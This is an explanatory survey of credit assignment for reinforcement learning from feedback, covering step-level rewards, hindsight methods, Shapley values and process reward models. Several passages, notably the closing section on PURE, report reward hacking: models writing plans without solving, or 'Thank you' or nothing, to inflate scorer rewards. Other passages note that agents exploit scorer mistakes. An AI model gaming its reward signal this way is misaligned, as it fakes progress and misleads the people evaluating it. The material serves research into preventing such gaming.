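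The two models agree on complete attempts that start from the same situation when actions have predictable results. V*(end) is 0 because nothing comes after the end, and V*(start) cancels because it is the same for both attempts. A designer can therefore avoid the disagreement by showing judges whole attempts, but will learn less about individual steps from each comparison.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 paper, examines what happens when judges compare segments by regret but the program fits rewards as if they were comparing sums. A segment's regret is the sum of its actions' advantages under the best policy, with the sign reversed, so the fitted "rewards" are really advantages. The best action in each situation should get 0 and every other action less. An agent that maximizes the sum of these numbers will still choose the best actions if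 the zero is in the right place, but comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine where zero falls. If every number is 0.1 too high, the agent gains a little from each extra step and may never finish, and if every number is too low, it may prefer to quit early.

Another option is to change how people judge instead of changing the model. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and how the question is asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) pursues this idea by trying to bring people's choices closer to the model the learning program assumes. If this works, the fitted rewards will be more accurate, but designers need to take care to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves.

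### Peaks and endings

Judging complete attempts avoids the problem of unfinished segments, but people don't simply add up what they see. The peak-end rule holds that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) credits the rule to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, and cites evidence from painful medical procedures, judgments of short but happy lives, and satisfaction with material goods. *PREFAB* (2026), a paper on people labeling their own emotions, cites evidence that the rule strongly influences ratings given afterwards. It also notes that most studies use single, separate experiences, and that peaks and endings are harder to define when many events overlap.

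For example, suppose a patient rates pain each minute and afterwards remembers the overall pain as the average of the worst rating and the last one.

| Procedure | Pain in each minute | Total pain | Remembered pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4, 8, 7 | 19 | 7.5 |
| Long | 4, 8, 7, 4, 2 | 25 | 5 |

The long procedure contains all the pain of the short one and 6 points more, but the patient remembers it as better. A program that fits a sum to these ratings can match the difference only by giving the two extra minutes of pain a positive reward. An agent trained on the result would earn more reward the longer it prolonged each procedure with mild pain. The patients don't want this, and even by their own ratings, a third or fourth extra minute at the same level of pain would add nothing.

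### Reward models with memory

A reward model that stores the worst moment so far could fit these ratings exactly. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) develops models that carry hidden information from step to step. One possible use it lists is learning from ratings distorted by the peak-end rule, such as customers' star ratings for a holiday-planning agent.

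Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, also let the importance of each step vary. Their model predicts the score as

w₁ × r̂₁ + … + w_H × r̂_H,

where each reward r̂ can depend on everything up to that step, and each weight w on the whole sequence. In the pain example, the weights could be large for the worst and last minutes and close to zero for the rest. They tested the model on simulated robots with scores that weren't plain sums. One score added up the squares of the step rewards, so big rewards counted for more. Another squared the total, and a third gave most of the weight to the best steps. The model consistently outperformed methods that lacked this flexibility, and it gave the most weight to the steps that really mattered most.

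In those tests, the experimenters had defined the scoring rule, so matching it was the right goal. With human ratings, a good match can be a problem. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling* points out that the mathematics is the same whether a person truly cares about the order of events or misremembers them. If travelers really value a good last day, the holiday planner should save the best for last. If the ending merely makes them forget a miserable week, a planner trained on an accurate model of their ratings will learn to neglect the week and spend the money on the final evening. The ratings alone can't show which is the case, but a designer can get some evidence by asking a sample of travelers how they feel each day and comparing the answers with their ratings at the end.

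## Measuring a step's contribution by changing it

When choices always occur together in the recorded trajectories, fitting step rewards to the scores can't determine how much each choice contributed. An agent that can return to an earlier situation can find out by changing one choice at a time.

Credit then has an exact meaning. If the agent took action a in situation s, the credit for a is

E[R | s, a, then c] − E[R | s, a′, then c],

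where a′ is a stated alternative and c is a rule for choosing everything that follows. Zhang gives a general version of this definition and points out that a different alternative, continuation or judge defines a different quantity.

Suppose the agent picks B, B, B in the all-success job and scores 1. The B at stage one can receive at least four different credits:

| Alternative at stage one | Choices at stages two and three | Credit for B |
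|---|---|---|
| A | B, B, as recorded | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| A coin flip | B, B, as recorded | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| A | Coin flips | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 |
| A coin flip | Coin flips | 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 |

All four credit values are correct, although the largest is eight times the smallest. Keeping the later choices fixed shows what this particular success depended on. Flipping the coins again for the later choices shows what the agent can expect to gain from picking B next time. If the alternative to B is also a coin flip, the credit is B's advantage under the coin-flipping policy. In the additive job, the credit depends only on the alternative, because B at stage one beats A by 3 points and a coin flip by 1.5, whatever follows.

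The continuation also includes luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts by asking what other actions would have led to if everything else, including chance events, had stayed the same. For the roofer, this means comparing a good seal and a poor one in the same winter. As Zhang notes, using the same winter for both changes the noise in the comparison but not its average over many winters.

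### Rerunning from intermediate points

Restarting a language model halfway through a solution is easy, because the situation is just the text so far. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this to replace PPO's critic. At each step of a solution, the model being trained finishes the problem K times, and its success rate estimates the value of that situation:

V̂(s) = (R₁ + … + R_K) / K.

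The credit for a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. If four of nine reruns started just before a step succeed, and eight of nine started just after it succeed, the step gets 8/9 − 4/9 = +0.44. This compares the step with what the model usually does at that point, so it estimates the step's advantage.

The VinePPO experiments used models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on grade-school and competition mathematics. Every method got 64 attempts per problem, and VinePPO used the settings tuned for PPO. With nine reruns per step, VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO for both models on both sets of problems.

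A ten-step solution needs about 90 extra completions, so each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates to match PPO's best accuracy, so it reached that accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and two-thirds with the large one.

To see why PPO lagged, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 completions from each step and treated their average result as the step's true value. PPO's critic explained 70–90% of the variance in results, the usual measure of how well a critic is trained, but for most of training it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. One possible reason is that a critic can explain much of the variance by recognizing which problems are hard, which doesn't help it choose between steps on the same problem.

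Nine reruns still give only a rough estimate of a step's credit. If the chance of success is 0.5 both before and after the step, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.24, and reducing that to 0.05 would take 200 reruns at each point. Training can tolerate the noise because it averages out over many solutions, but finding out whether one particular step helped takes many more than nine reruns.

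A necessary step can also get almost no credit from this method. For the agent that picks B nine times in ten, picking B at stage one raises the chance of success from 0.729 to 0.81, a credit of about 0.08. If the agent always picks B, the credit is 0. A credit of 0 is right for training, because the agent has nothing left to learn at that stage, but it doesn't show that success depended on B.

### Removing a step and replaying the rest

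Deleting a step addresses that question more directly. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a successful trajectory, deletes one step and replays the remaining actions in the environment. If the task still succeeds, it labels the deleted step redundant, along with any later steps that became impossible without it. Otherwise it labels the deleted step necessary.

In one example, an agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It goes to a drawer and opens it, does the same with a second drawer, finds the knife on a countertop, washes it at the sink and puts it on the table. The four drawer steps are redundant because the task succeeds without them, but it fails if any of the other six steps is deleted.

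A failure doesn't prove that the deleted step was necessary, though, as Wen and colleagues show with another example. An agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, comes back and takes the clothes. Deleting only the return trip leaves the agent in the bathroom, so the task fails, even though the whole detour was unnecessary. Their procedure handles this case because it tests steps in order and leaves out those it has already found redundant, so the trip to the bathroom is already gone when it tests the return trip.

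The order of deletion can also decide which step gets the credit. When either of two steps would be enough, the procedure deletes the first and labels it redundant because the task still succeeds. It then deletes the second as well and labels it necessary because the task now fails. Starting from the last step would reverse the labels.

Replay can catch a fault that outcome-only training misses, such as the log file that the software-repair agent deleted while fixing a bug. The tests still pass in a replay without the deletion, so the deletion is redundant and a designer can penalize it. (Deleting a failing test would still count as necessary.)

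Careful checking looks redundant in the same way. If an agent reads a file before editing it, a replay that skips the reading gives the same result, because the replay already contains the right edit. Wen and colleagues therefore label all information-gathering steps necessary without testing them. This exemption doesn't cover opening the drawers, because moving around and opening things changes the environment. Yet the agent couldn't have known that the knife was on the countertop. Penalizing it for opening drawers may teach it where knives usually are, but may also discourage sensible searching.

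In their training runs, a successful run earns 10 points minus the share of redundant steps, so the knife run earns 9.6. The agent gets extra credit for necessary steps and also trains on edited copies of its own trajectories. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld's household tasks, against 87.5% with GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated store with more than a million products, its success rate was 82.0%, against 65.9%. Removing the edited trajectories hurt performance more than removing the step credit, so credit assignment explains only part of the gain.

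Each training step took about 1.5 times as long as with GRPO. The replays don't run the language model, so they need only ordinary processors, but the environment must respond identically each time. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments where many steps only gather information, the method beat GRPO by about 3 points on familiar kinds of task.

Deletion is harder to interpret in written reasoning because later steps often repeat earlier results. Zhang describes a method called SPRO that removes a step from a solution and measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls. If one line works out that 17 × 24 = 408 and the next begins with 408, deleting the first line may not lower that chance, even though the second line took the number from it.

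### Working back from the outcome

Reruns and replays both require extra runs. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, extract a comparison from the runs the agent already has. They compare how often the agent takes an action in general with how often it had taken that action when a certain outcome followed. For an outcome u, the ratio is

h(a | s, u) / π(s, a) = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s),

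where h is the probability that the agent took action a in situation s, given that u happened later. The right-hand side follows from Bayes' rule. A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to the chance of u.

At stage one, the coin-flipper picks B half the time, but it picked B in every run that succeeded. The ratio is therefore 1/0.5 = 2 for B and 0/0.5 = 0 for A. Subtracting 1 from each ratio and multiplying by the average score of 0.125 gives advantages of +0.125 for B and −0.125 for A. So the agent can learn from a success about the option it didn't take as well as the one it did.

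Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a version that multiplies the final score by 1 − π/h, using only runs that contain the action. For B, this factor is 0.5 after a success, and a quarter of runs that begin with B succeed, so the average is again 0.125. The formula fails for A because it requires that every possible score could follow the action, and a score of 1 never follows A. All runs with A score 0, so the formula gives A a credit of 0 instead of −0.125.

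#### When the outcome reveals every action

The agent doesn't know h, so a model has to learn it by predicting past actions from what happened later. In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) found a serious problem with predicting them from later situations. If a later situation records everything the agent did, the action can be predicted from it with certainty, and h is 1 for that action whether it helped or not. They proved that when every sequence of actions leads to a different situation, the method is the same as the Monte Carlo policy gradient and is just as noisy. This applies to a language model's transcript, because it records every action the model took.

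Their remedy is to predict the action from the reward alone, or from a description of what earned it. The contribution of an action is then

w(s, a, u) = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1,

where u contains enough information to determine the reward but as little else as possible. In a simplified setting, they proved that extra detail in u can only add variance. The reward's size isn't always enough, however. If opening a door and eating an apple both earn one point, u should say which of them happened.

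They tested this on a task in which the agent must pick up a key and use it much later to open a door. As the distance between key and door grew, the original hindsight method and the other methods they compared got worse, while theirs kept performing well. The environments were small enough for the program to consider every possible action in turn.

#### Hindsight for language-model agents

Language models have too many possible actions for that. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead shows the model the successful final situation and measures how probable each of its earlier actions becomes. The model only scores existing text, so the measurement takes about 8.3% of training time.

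They divide an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the trajectory, because they consider the divisor the formula requires, the action's ordinary probability, too hard to calculate. This can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose knowing the outcome raises the probability of a decisive action from 0.1 to 0.6 and leaves a routine action at 0.99. The true ratios are 6 and 1. If the trajectory's average hindsight probability is 0.8, the method gives 0.75 to the decisive action and 1.24 to the routine one.

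The trained agents nevertheless did well. The table shows success rates for the same 7-billion-parameter model in two papers:

| | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, new method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| Wen and colleagues | 87.5% | 95.3% | 65.9% | 82.0% |

The two GRPO figures for ALFWorld differ by 10 points, which is more than Wen and colleagues' whole gain, so the size of an improvement depends heavily on whose baseline is used. Tan and colleagues took their baseline figures from earlier papers. In their comparison, GiGPO, an older method that compares actions taken in the same situation, scored 90.8% on ALFWorld, less than a point behind their own method.

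Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show that in some environments there is no need to estimate h at all. If each action has a predictable result and the chance of success depends only on the current situation, the hindsight ratio equals

(chance of success after the action) / (chance of success before it).

VinePPO subtracts these two numbers. When the coin-flipper picks B, B, B, its chance of success rises from 0.125 to 0.25, 0.5 and finally 1. Subtracting gives the last B four times as much credit as the first, while dividing gives all three the same credit because each doubles the chance. In any given situation, both rules still give the most credit to the action that leads to the highest chance of success.

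Zhu and colleagues estimate these chances by merging a group of attempts into a map of the situations they passed through. On ALFWorld, the method improved on GRPO by up to 24.6 points and on the strongest competing step-level method by up to 4.7. It needs attempts that pass through identical situations, because it has nothing to compare when only one attempt visits a situation.

### When the credits don't add up

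Removing steps one at a time can give credits that add up to far more or far less than the score. In the all-success job, removing any one of the three Bs lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each B gets a credit of 1 and the credits total 3. If either of two steps is enough to succeed and the agent does both, removing one doesn't change the score, so each step gets a credit of 0, even though the agent would have failed if it had done neither.

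The Shapley value, from the theory of how to share the gains of a cooperating group, avoids this. Imagine adding the steps one at a time in random order and giving each step whatever it adds to the score. Its Shapley value is the average over all orders. With v(Z) for the score when the agent takes only the steps in set Z, the value of step t is

φ_t = sum over all sets Z without t of [ |Z|! (H − |Z| − 1)! / H! ] × [v(Z with t) − v(Z)],

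where |Z| is the number of steps in Z and H the number in the job. In the all-success job, a step adds the point only if it comes last, which happens in a third of the orders. In the either-step job, it adds the point only if it comes first, which happens in half of them.

| Job | Credit from removing each step | Total | Shapley values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three steps needed | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
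| Either of two steps enough | 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this division meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the total, interchangeable steps must get equal credit, and a step that never changes the score must get nothing. Finally, when a score is the sum of two others, each step's credit must be the sum of its credits for those two.

If one accepts the conditions, this settles how to divide a point, but it doesn't settle responsibility. When a job needs both of its two steps, each step has a Shapley value of 1/2, the same as when either step is enough. But skipping one step makes the job fail only when both are needed. Someone deciding whether to skip a step needs to know which kind of job they have, and they can't work that out from the Shapley values.

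Three steps can each be fully responsible for a success, in the sense that the trajectory would have failed if any one of them had been missing. The requirement that credits add up to the score is an accounting convention. It is useful when the credits will serve as rewards, because giving 3 points of reward for a 1-point success would distort the agent's choices.

Shapley values can mislead even when used as rewards. In the either-step job, the second step is worthless once the agent has done the first. If the second step carries an effort penalty of 0.3 and the agent receives its Shapley value of 1/2, the agent still gains 0.2 by doing it. Doing it also lowers the first step's credit from 1 to 1/2, but algorithms that judge each step only by rewards from that step onward ignore that drop when they evaluate the second step.

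#### Shapley values with a stated baseline

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) replaces steps with choices from a baseline policy instead of deleting them. If a replacement leads to a new situation, the agent chooses its later actions afresh. Where nothing changes, the simulation reuses the recorded actions and chance events, so that differences in luck don't affect the comparison.

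This version fixes the problem with the second step, provided the situation records that the agent has already done the first. With a coin-flipping policy as the baseline, the first step gets 0.25 and the second gets 0. The credits now add up to 0.25, the amount by which the result beat the baseline, which succeeds 75% of the time.

The choice of baseline can change how much credit each step gets. Li and colleagues examined a 13-step solution to a puzzle in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. When the baseline is random behavior, all the steps get fairly similar credit, because nearly every one has to be right. The steps after the door get almost no credit when the baseline is a policy that already walks toward the goal but ignores walls.

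Li and colleagues also tested whether these credits speed up learning. In one task, the first of 100 actions leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin flip decides it. Without noise in the rewards, several existing methods did as well as their method or better. With added noise whose standard deviation was three times the reward at stake, their method succeeded more often than any of the others. The method doubled the simulation needed per attempt but took at most a quarter as many attempts.

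The other task was a chain of up to 25 choices in which every wrong choice ends the attempt with a small reward. All the methods started with one recorded success. Only Li and colleagues' method kept working beyond ten choices, and it needed a rule for replaying the most informative parts of past attempts. The method simulated 16 variations of each attempt, so it needed fewer attempts but not less total computation. It got worse on the longest chains because changing several choices at random almost always breaks a correct sequence.

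Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for most real tasks because H steps have 2^H subsets, which is more than a million for 20 steps. Zhang describes SCAR, which splits a chain of reasoning into segments and estimates their Shapley values from a sample of these subsets.

### What a log can't show

All these methods depend on being able to find out what would have happened after a different action. Zhang proves two results about when that is possible.

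Suppose an experimenter restores the exact situation before a step, tries the recorded action in one branch and the alternative in another, and uses the same continuation rule and judge for both. The average difference between the branches' scores is an unbiased estimate of the step's credit, and averaging over more pairs makes it as precise as needed.

For an agent that repairs software, "exactly the same situation" includes the files, running programs and anything else that could affect the result. Feeding the transcript back into the model restores none of these. Even for pure text, replaying the transcript may not reproduce the model's internal state exactly, so Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results differ.

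The negative result concerns logs that contain only text, actions and results. Zhang's proof uses a hidden coin. For example, the coin could be a server's warning light that comes on in half of all jobs but isn't recorded in the log. The engineer restarts the server only when the light is on. Every job succeeds, so the log shows a restart in half the jobs and a score of 1 in all of them.

Two different worlds would produce this log:

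| Light | Engineer's choice | Score | Other choice, if restarts help | Other choice, if restarts hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Restart | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Off | Leave running | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If restarts help, jobs with the light on would have failed without a restart. Restarting then raises the score by 1 in half of the jobs and doesn't change it in the rest, so its average credit is +1/2. If restarts hurt, jobs with the light off would have failed with a restart, and the average credit is −1/2. The two worlds differ only in the results of choices the engineer never made, so even an endless log would look the same in both. Comparing the average scores with and without a restart gives 1 − 1 = 0, which is wrong in either world.

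Zhang lists two conditions for learning credit from logs without restoring situations. Among cases that look the same in the log, the choice of action must be unrelated to anything else that affects the result, and both actions must sometimes occur. The engineer's log violates the first condition because the engineer's choice depends on the light, which the log doesn't record. Recording the light would fix this but violate the second condition, because the engineer never leaves the server running when the light is on.

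The same limit applies to a language model that reads the log. It may correctly predict that restarts usually help, but that prediction is based on information about other servers. Zhang therefore treats the judgments of critics and language models as predictions until someone has checked them against real interventions.

A few random choices would show whether restarts help or hurt. If the engineer flips a coin to decide whether to restart, a quarter of those jobs will fail, whichever is true. A failure after leaving the server running means that restarts help, and a failure after a restart means that they hurt. On average, it takes four such jobs to see the first failure.

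Randomizing is also the most reliable option when nobody can restore the situation, as with surgery on a patient. It estimates the surgery's average effect across patients but can't show whether a particular patient would have recovered without surgery.

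## Training a model to score steps

VinePPO has to run new completions for every trajectory it scores. A designer can avoid this by labeling a limited number of steps and training a model to predict the labels of new ones. This model, called a process reward model, takes the task and everything the agent has done so far as input and scores the latest step. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that an outcome reward model, which gives one score to the whole attempt, is formally a process reward model that treats the attempt as a single step.

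These scores can be used for reranking, where an agent makes many attempts and the system keeps the one with the best scores, or as step rewards in training. Training is riskier because the agent learns to do whatever raises its scores, including exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It counted wrong answers and, separately, right answers with at least one wrong step. For example, one problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still got the right answer, 12, by multiplying six by two.

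People compared the model's solutions with reference solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. A step was a major mistake if it stated something false or if the model would have to undo it to reach the answer. Steps before the mistake were labeled correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

| Training | How the system chose among 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning behind right answers |
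|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as imitating full solutions and used far less labeled text, but more of those right answers came from bad reasoning. The reasoning error rates are rough, since they come from 200 problems per model and depend on how disagreements between raters are counted. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on an error and 31.7% if one rater were enough.

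The process reward model barely beat the outcome reward model, even though the outcome model learned only from whether each attempt's final answer was right. When Uesato and colleagues had the outcome model score individual steps, its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where wrong steps are less likely to spoil the result.

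Six months later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried a harder set of competition problems called MATH, using about 800,000 human step labels. They generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. With the process reward model, the chosen solution was right for 78% of a representative set of test problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports that this model beat the outcome reward model throughout, and that its lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. Because the test only reranked solutions and counted only final answers, it doesn't show what happens when an agent trains on the scores, or how often right answers came from wrong reasoning.

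OpenAI also argued for step labels on alignment grounds, because they directly reward reasoning that people endorse. Safer methods often perform somewhat worse, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Here the tax was negative, because the method OpenAI considered safer also performed better. OpenAI said it didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

### Labels without human readers

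Much of the work since then has tried to make step labels cheaper. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) label a step by having a language model finish the solution from that point eight times. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. They trained their scorer on hard labels, which are simpler to use but lose a lot of information. A step that leaves the model with a 10% chance of success will count as good 57% of the time, because only one of the eight completions has to succeed. A sound step on a very hard problem that leaves a 5% chance will count as bad about two times in three.

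Training a 7-billion-parameter model with the scorer's step rewards still raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% after training with an outcome reward model. Wang and colleagues also used the scorer to rerank solutions, giving each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. Choosing among 256 attempts per problem from a larger model this way gave a right answer 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% using the outcome reward model.

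A designer can also get step scores from outcome labels alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model so that, up to a constant factor,

log(π_new(τ) / π_old(τ))

predicts whether attempt τ succeeds, where π_old is the model before this training. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Adding the terms within a step gives that step's score. If training doubles the probability of one step and halves that of another, they score +0.69 and −0.69. This is return decomposition again, with a language model supplying the step rewards. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

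A language model can also label steps by judging them against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In the rubric from *VersaPRM* (2025), a good step is accurate, easy to verify, consistent with what came before and reasonable to try, even if it leads nowhere. A step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad. This rule makes judging easier, but a scorer trained on such labels may give low scores to correct steps that are hard to check.

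Some newer scorers write out their reasons before scoring a step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains one for systems that look up documents. The scorer checks both the logic of a step and whether the retrieved passages support it. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a scorer for biology lab protocols.

These sources of labels can disagree about the same step. Suppose a model makes an arithmetic slip and corrects it two lines later. Uesato and colleagues' rule marks the correction as incorrect because it comes after the first major mistake. *VersaPRM*'s rubric can mark the correction as good. *Math-Shepherd*'s method can mark even the slip as good if the model usually recovers from it. Because the meaning of "correct" becomes ambiguous after the first error, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes training scorers only to predict where that error falls. If a scorer gives three steps a 0.9, 0.8 and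 0.3 chance of being correct, the probability that the first error is at step three is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.50.

### Values and changes in value

Labels from sampled completions estimate an action value, the chance of success after a step. Action values are useful for comparing next steps from the same point, but they make poor step rewards. Suppose an agent takes ten steps that each leave a 0.9 chance of success. If each step's reward is its action value, the agent collects 9 points even if it never finishes the task, while an agent that finishes in one step collects only 1.

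Rewarding the change in value avoids this. The ten idle steps earn 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 each, and finishing earns 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. If time runs out before the agent finishes, the value drops to 0 and the agent loses 0.9. As with potential-based bonuses, the intermediate values cancel, so the total reward equals the net change in value.

Jia and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take any policy μ, good or bad, and use its advantages as the step rewards for training another policy π. The average total reward is then

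J(π) − J(μ),

where J is a policy's average score on the real task. J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so whichever policy earns the most reward also does best on the task. They also prove that action values lack this property. In their counterexample, maximizing the sum of values produces a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of a point, on a task where scores run from 0 to 1.

Making every attempt the same length doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a task has two stages and starts with a choice between left and right. Going left gives a 0.6 chance of success whatever the agent does next. Going right leads to a second choice, where one option always succeeds and the other always fails. The policy μ goes left or right with equal probability, and after going right it picks the winning option with probability 0.1. Its value at the start is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

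| Route | Chance of success | Sum of μ's action values | Sum of μ's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| Right, then the winning option | 1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 |

Going left has the higher value because μ handles the right-hand route badly, but going right has the higher total advantage. Each total is exactly 0.35 below the true chance of success.

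This result assumes that the scorer knows μ's advantages exactly. With an imperfect scorer, the possible loss grows with the number of steps.

### Whose progress to measure

Rewarding steps with any policy's advantages leaves the best policy unchanged, but an agent learns much faster from some policies' advantages than from others. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "prover" for the policy whose chance of success it measures. If the agent serves as its own prover, its advantages add nothing, because standard training on the outcome already uses them. A prover that nearly always fails, or one that can recover from almost any mistake, gives every step a score close to 0.

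A useful prover succeeds after good steps and fails after bad ones. One way to build one is to let the agent try K times and keep the best attempt, which turns a success rate of p into 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises the agent's own chance of success from 5% to 10%:

| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, one attempt | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
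| Best of 4 attempts | 19% | 34% | 16 points |
| Best of 100 attempts | 99.4% | almost 100% | 0.6 points |

A prover can even be weaker than the agent, as long as it distinguishes between the steps the agent takes. In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, Setlur and colleagues trained a scorer to predict a prover's progress and added its scores to the outcome reward. This training needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training with an outcome reward model, and the final accuracy was more than 6% higher. They note that earlier automated step scorers had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%.

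Jia and colleagues' guarantee doesn't fully cover this method. It requires the agent to count all the advantages that follow an action, while Setlur and colleagues credit each step with

Q_π(s, a) + α × Adv_μ(s, a),

which includes only that step's own progress under the prover. In the two-stage example, going right scores −0.25 under μ. Suppose the agent already knows the winning option, so that going right succeeds every time. Its credit for going right is 1 − 0.25α and its credit for going left is 0.6 + 0.25α. If α is above 0.8, training favors the worse route. The outcome therefore has to keep enough weight to overrule the prover.

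### Progress in a long search

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, apply the same idea to agents that search for information over as many as 60 turns. They don't train a scorer. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript so far, and the system measures how probable this copy finds the correct answer. The gap d is minus the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. A tool call that changes the gap from d to d′ earns

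log(d / d′).

Halving the gap earns log 2, about 0.69, however large the gap was. If four successive transcripts have gaps of 4, 2, 2 and 1, the three tool calls between them earn 0.69, 0 and 0.69. The total, log 4, depends only on the first and last gaps.

A search may return only links, so the agent sees the evidence only after opening one. To credit the search too, Tao and colleagues average the progress over three tool calls, giving later calls less weight. With this averaging, the cancellation is no longer exact. They add this credit to the usual GRPO credit for the final answer.

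The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark of hard search questions.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 7.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| 30 billion parameters | 8.4% | 36.4% | 42.6% |

Both versions of TRACE also beat GRPO on three benchmarks that use the open web. On BrowseComp-Plus, another method without turn-level credit reached 39.7% with the larger model, about three points behind TRACE. Tao and colleagues caution that their controlled comparisons used single training runs. Looking too far ahead lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 28.9%, slightly worse than GRPO.

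The method needs a short, known answer. It is unclear whether the probability of one reference solution would measure progress on a software repair that changes several files, since many repairs could work.

### Planning without solving

Most evidence of exploitation comes from scorers used as rewards in training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on OpenAI's human step labels and used it to train math models with a method called PURE. When they credited each step with the sum of the scores from that point on, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five math tests, down from 39.5% before training. It had learned to write steps that described how to approach a problem without solving it.

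The table shows how this can happen, using made-up scores for a failed attempt.

| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Worst remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe an approach | +0.5 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Add detail to the plan | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Calculate, with an error | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| State the result | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

Summing encourages the planning steps and discourages the calculation. PURE instead credits each step with the lowest score still to come, including its own, and gives no credit to steps after the worst one. Many systems rerank solutions the same way, by their weakest step. Planning no longer gets credit when it leads to a bad calculation, and extra good steps can't raise the total. With this change, training with the scorer alone worked about as well as training with checked final answers, and reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many updates.

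But a model can also avoid a low worst score by writing less. In the example, an attempt that stops after the plan has a worst score of +0.5, the same as a complete solution whose steps all score +0.5. In the experiments, training on the scorer alone eventually failed every time. In one run, the scores kept rising after update 270 while accuracy fell sharply. Models learned to write "Thank you" or nothing. The scorer gave these steps high scores because it reads from left to right, so a step's score can't reflect that no solution follows.

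Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by checking the final answers to about 800 of the training problems (10%). With their strongest starting model, this mixture of the scorer and checked answers averaged 53.3% on the five tests, compared with 48.3% for training on checked answers alone. They report 49.3% for the scorer alone, although the five scores they list average 48.3%. Nearly all of the mixture's lead comes from one test, on which it scored 82.5% and both alternatives scored 60.0%. On the other four tests, the three averages are within a point. The mixture also did best with two other starting models, by two to three points.

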